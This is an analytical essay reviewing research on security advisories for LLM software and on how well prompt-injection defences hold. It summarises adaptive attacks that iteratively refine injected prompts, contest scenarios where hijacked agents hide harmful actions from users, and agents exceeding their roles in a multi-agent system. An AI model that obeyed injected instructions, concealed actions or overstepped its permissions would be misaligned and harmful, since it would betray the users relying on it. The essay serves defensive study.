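In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues collected 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. They searched for keywords such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp", then checked what each of the 133 affected packages was for. They found that 226 advisories concerned packages built around language models, 34 concerned packages often used with them, such as databases, and 35 concerned unrelated software that happened to match a keyword.

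The researchers chose 100 advisories at random from the first two groups. Two researchers independently assigned each advisory to one or more categories from the 2025 OWASP list, then settled their disagreements. The advisories already had CWE labels for the type of coding mistake. The table shows the six most common OWASP categories and the six most common CWE labels.

| CWE label | Count in 295 advisories | OWASP label | Count in 100 advisories |
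|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 24 | Supply Chain | 44 |
| Deserialization of untrusted data | 22 | Excessive Agency | 20 |
| Command injection | 22 | Prompt Injection | 18 |
| Operating system command injection | 19 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 17 |
| Cross-site scripting | 19 | Unbounded Consumption | 17 |
| Path traversal | 18 | Improper Output Handling | 12 |

The CWE labels could describe almost any collection of web software, and Shifat and colleagues found no sign of a new type of coding mistake. But the OWASP labels suggest a new set of dangers, and 37 of the 100 advisories had more than one OWASP label.

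Both descriptions can fit the same flaw. Suppose a tool puts the model's text into an operating system command, and an attacker can influence that text through a prompt. This is command injection under CWE, a type of flaw much older than language models, and prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency under the OWASP list. Seven of the 100 advisories had all three OWASP labels.

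Each result depends heavily on the list. Advisories take their CWE labels from an existing catalogue, so a new weakness would appear under a poorly fitting label or with no label. Even MITRE's entry for unchecked AI output is not meant for labelling real vulnerabilities. The method would therefore probably produce the result "no new weakness class" even if one existed.

The OWASP list has the opposite bias because it contains only risks to AI applications. Its Supply Chain category is broad enough to include ordinary flaws in any component that other developers use. Nine advisories in this category involved operating system command injection, and six involved missing authentication. The 44% figure is therefore weak evidence that AI has created a new supply chain problem.

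Other researchers have used stricter definitions and found far fewer AI-specific flaws. Only 1.4% of the flaws that Ma and colleagues collected needed the model to take part. The auditors who made ten AI-specific findings matched just one previously disclosed flaw to an OWASP category. The samples also differ, but the difference in definitions probably matters more.

Shifat and colleagues recommend using both lists and note that GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a model is involved. Adding one would take little work and would save researchers from guessing from keywords.

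### Applications and inference software

Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, in *Security in the Wild*, examined 50 advisories published up to June 2025. Twenty-one came from ten popular applications, such as chat interfaces. The other 29 came from three projects the researchers class as local inference software: vLLM (18), llama.cpp (nine) and an Amazon library (two).

The applications mostly had web flaws, including six that allowed server-side request forgery and five that allowed cross-site scripting. In the inference software, ten flaws let an attacker interrupt the service and seven allowed remote code execution. Many of these involved deserialization or memory errors. A developer securing a chat interface should therefore look for different mistakes from one securing llama.cpp.

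Fifteen of the 29 inference advisories had no CWE label, compared with three of the 21 application advisories. Some of the unlabelled flaws involved features that ordinary programs lack. For example, if prompts share a cache, the server may respond faster to one that begins like an earlier prompt. An attacker who measures the delay might learn what another user had asked.

Gomez-Rangel and colleagues describe such problems as new classes of vulnerability that the CWE list does not cover well, but elsewhere in the same paper they conclude that this software does not introduce entirely new classes. The disagreement is again partly about labels, because leaking secrets through response times is an old kind of flaw that now appears in a new place, a cache of other people's prompts.

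They also call three of the application flaws "LLM-specific" because the flaws exposed chats or the keys to a model. A missing access check caused all three. Ma and colleagues' test would classify these flaws differently because it depends on how an attack works rather than on what the attacker gains.

The paper reports a median repair time of 41 days for applications and 398.5 days for inference software. It measures repair time from the release of the first affected version to the release of the fix, which includes the period before anyone had noticed the flaw. When an advisory did not name the first affected version, the researchers assumed that the flaw had existed since the project began. They made this assumption for about half of the inference flaws, which may exaggerate the gap.

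### What 719 CVEs measure

The largest of the three counts, and the hardest to interpret, comes from *An Analysis of Real-World Vulnerabilities and Root Causes* by Moia, Meneses and Sanz. They found 719 CVEs from 2019 to 2024 in 93 libraries that developers use to build or run language models. More than 62% of the CVEs had high or critical severity.

TensorFlow accounted for 430 of the CVEs and Airflow, a general tool for scheduling computer tasks, for another 98, which together make up 73% of the total. No CVEs were found for 58 of the libraries. Division by zero, null pointers and failed internal checks were among the most common weaknesses, and they are typical of the crashes that researchers caused by testing TensorFlow's operators. The busiest quarter was the second of 2021, with 112 CVEs, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Although the paper is about the supply chain of language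 models, its figures mostly reflect a burst of work on one older framework.

vLLM has no CVEs in this dataset but 18 advisories in the 50-advisory study. Moia and colleagues collected their data in November 2024 and included only CVEs that the US National Vulnerability Database had finished analysing. The other study ran until June 2025 and used GitHub's own advisories. Somebody choosing an inference server could conclude from one that vLLM was unusually safe and from the other that it was unusually dangerous. Neither conclusion would be justified.

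The paper also reports that a library's number of CVEs correlates strongly with its number of GitHub forks, which are users' own copies of its code (0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The correlation with the amount of code is much weaker, at 0.29. This fits the idea that researchers look for flaws in popular software. However, TensorFlow has by far the most CVEs and forks, and a single outlier can produce much of such a correlation.

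### Flaws that never reach the lists

Attacks through a model are especially likely to be missing from these records, partly because companies such as OpenAI and NVIDIA limit what should get a CVE. No study here measures how many working prompt injections have gone unrecorded, so nobody can correct the counts for them.

Lists of exploited flaws come closer to measuring harm. The flaws that CISA has listed in Ray, LiteLLM and Langflow's code check are all conventional, and the attacker who broke into NEAR AI also used a flaw in the inference server.

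This is good evidence that attackers exploit conventional flaws, but weaker evidence that they don't use prompt injection. CISA's list includes only flaws with CVEs. Victims may also be more likely to notice a cryptocurrency miner than an assistant that followed the wrong instructions and gave a normal-looking answer.

SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point detected about five times as many prompt injections in outside content in May 2026 as in March. These injections made up almost 1% of the prompts it observed. Check Point sells protection against such attacks, and the attempts it detected may not have worked, so the figures suggest growing interest from attackers but do not measure the damage.

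### How well do defences against prompt injection hold?

Developers largely know how to prevent SQL injection. They send the query and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that this remedy is unavailable for language models. A model receives instructions and data as one series of tokens, with no built-in distinction between the two, and predicts the next token.

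The NCSC compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges for them. The agency warns that prompt injection may never be completely preventable (ITPro, *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*). It advises developers to limit the damage instead, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is too great (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*). In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

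Many published defences had seemed to work almost perfectly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, suspected that this was because their developers had tested them on old attacks. They took 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and adapted their attacks to each one. The automated attacks repeated a simple cycle:

1. Write several candidate prompts.
2. Try them on the defended model and score how close each came to succeeding.
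3. Keep the best ones.
4. Use the scores to write better candidates.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. These included spotlighting, which uses special markers to show the model which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. In one adapted attack, the injected text presented several steps, such as adding a stranger to a Slack channel, as prerequisites for the user's task. Repeating the user's request does not help if the model treats the attacker's steps as part of it.

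Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves a lot of computing power and did not try to measure the resources an attack requires. Their results show that these defences can fail, but not that every criminal could defeat them with few resources. They also found gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and recommend methods that work directly with text. Several of these researchers are known for work on adversarial examples, so their finding is notable support for the view that attackers don't need gradients.

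The models themselves have become harder to attack, at least per attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

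A low rate per attempt gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once within about 139 attempts, and sending that many emails costs almost nothing. At 8.5%, it takes about eight attempts. These estimates are rough because real attempts are not independent and some scenarios were harder than others.

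Unlike most attackers, the contestants could also see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, which allowed the attacker only one message. Newer models have replaced most of those in the contest and may resist better, but training on more attacks does not guarantee this. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a case in which such training made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

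Restricting what an agent can do seems more promising. Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested 14 types of attack on a system of six cooperating agents. Four of the six could exceed their permitted role when the only protection was instructions in the system prompt. Nandy signed the messages between agents, cleaned their inputs and outputs, monitored their communication for unusual patterns and gave each agent only the tools it needed. Together, these measures cut the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

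Limiting the tools eliminated one group of attacks, those in which an agent gained privileges it should not have. This makes sense because the limit does not depend on the model recognizing an attack. The overall figure of 4.2% comes from a single system, and an attacker who studied these defences might succeed more often.

### Where is the greater danger?

Those who consider the surrounding software the main present risk can cite real attacks. Attackers have taken over Ray clusters, stolen data from NEAR AI and demanded a ransom after entering through Langflow. Many such attacks work every time, and they can give the intruder control of a whole server and its keys. Fixes for most of the flaws already exist. If attackers choose the easiest method, as Apruzzese and colleagues argue, they have little reason to spend days on a prompt injection while thousands of servers have no password. For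 most operators, installing updates and closing open servers would probably prevent more harm this year than any defence for the model.

But that argument depends on how many easy targets there are now. An operator can fix a missing login by installing the right update, whereas a model may remain vulnerable to prompt injection however often it is updated. As AI auditors find more conventional flaws before attackers do, attacks that no patch can stop should make up a larger share of those that remain. Companies are also giving agents more permissions, so one successful injection can do more damage. On this view, the model's inability to separate instructions from data is the deeper problem, even if it has caused less recorded harm so far.

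Bullwinkel and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect prompt injection to become much harder to exploit, as layers of defence have done for the buffer overflow, a type of memory error that was a major danger in the early 2000s. The comparison is imperfect because one of the main defences against buffer overflows is to have the processor refuse to run anything stored in memory set aside for data. That requires separating code from data, which a language model cannot reliably do. Limiting what an attacker can reach after a defence fails does apply to both problems.

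This limit has to be in the software, which is the best reason for studying the two problems together. The attack on Cursor, for example, needed both a prompt injection and a missing check on new settings files. An auditor who looked only at the code might have dismissed the missing check, because the assistant was supposed to write files for its user. If the auditor had looked only at the model, they would have reported another prompt injection that nobody could fix, even though adding the check was enough to stop the attack.

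A combined approach also has drawbacks. Few people are expert in both memory errors and the behaviour of language models, and much of the work doesn't require both. Somebody fixing an integer overflow in llama.cpp gains little from knowing how prompt injection works. Combining the two matters most for agents that read text from strangers and can also act on it. An insurer could install every update for its document assistant and still lose money if someone could use a claim letter to trick the assistant into approving a payment.
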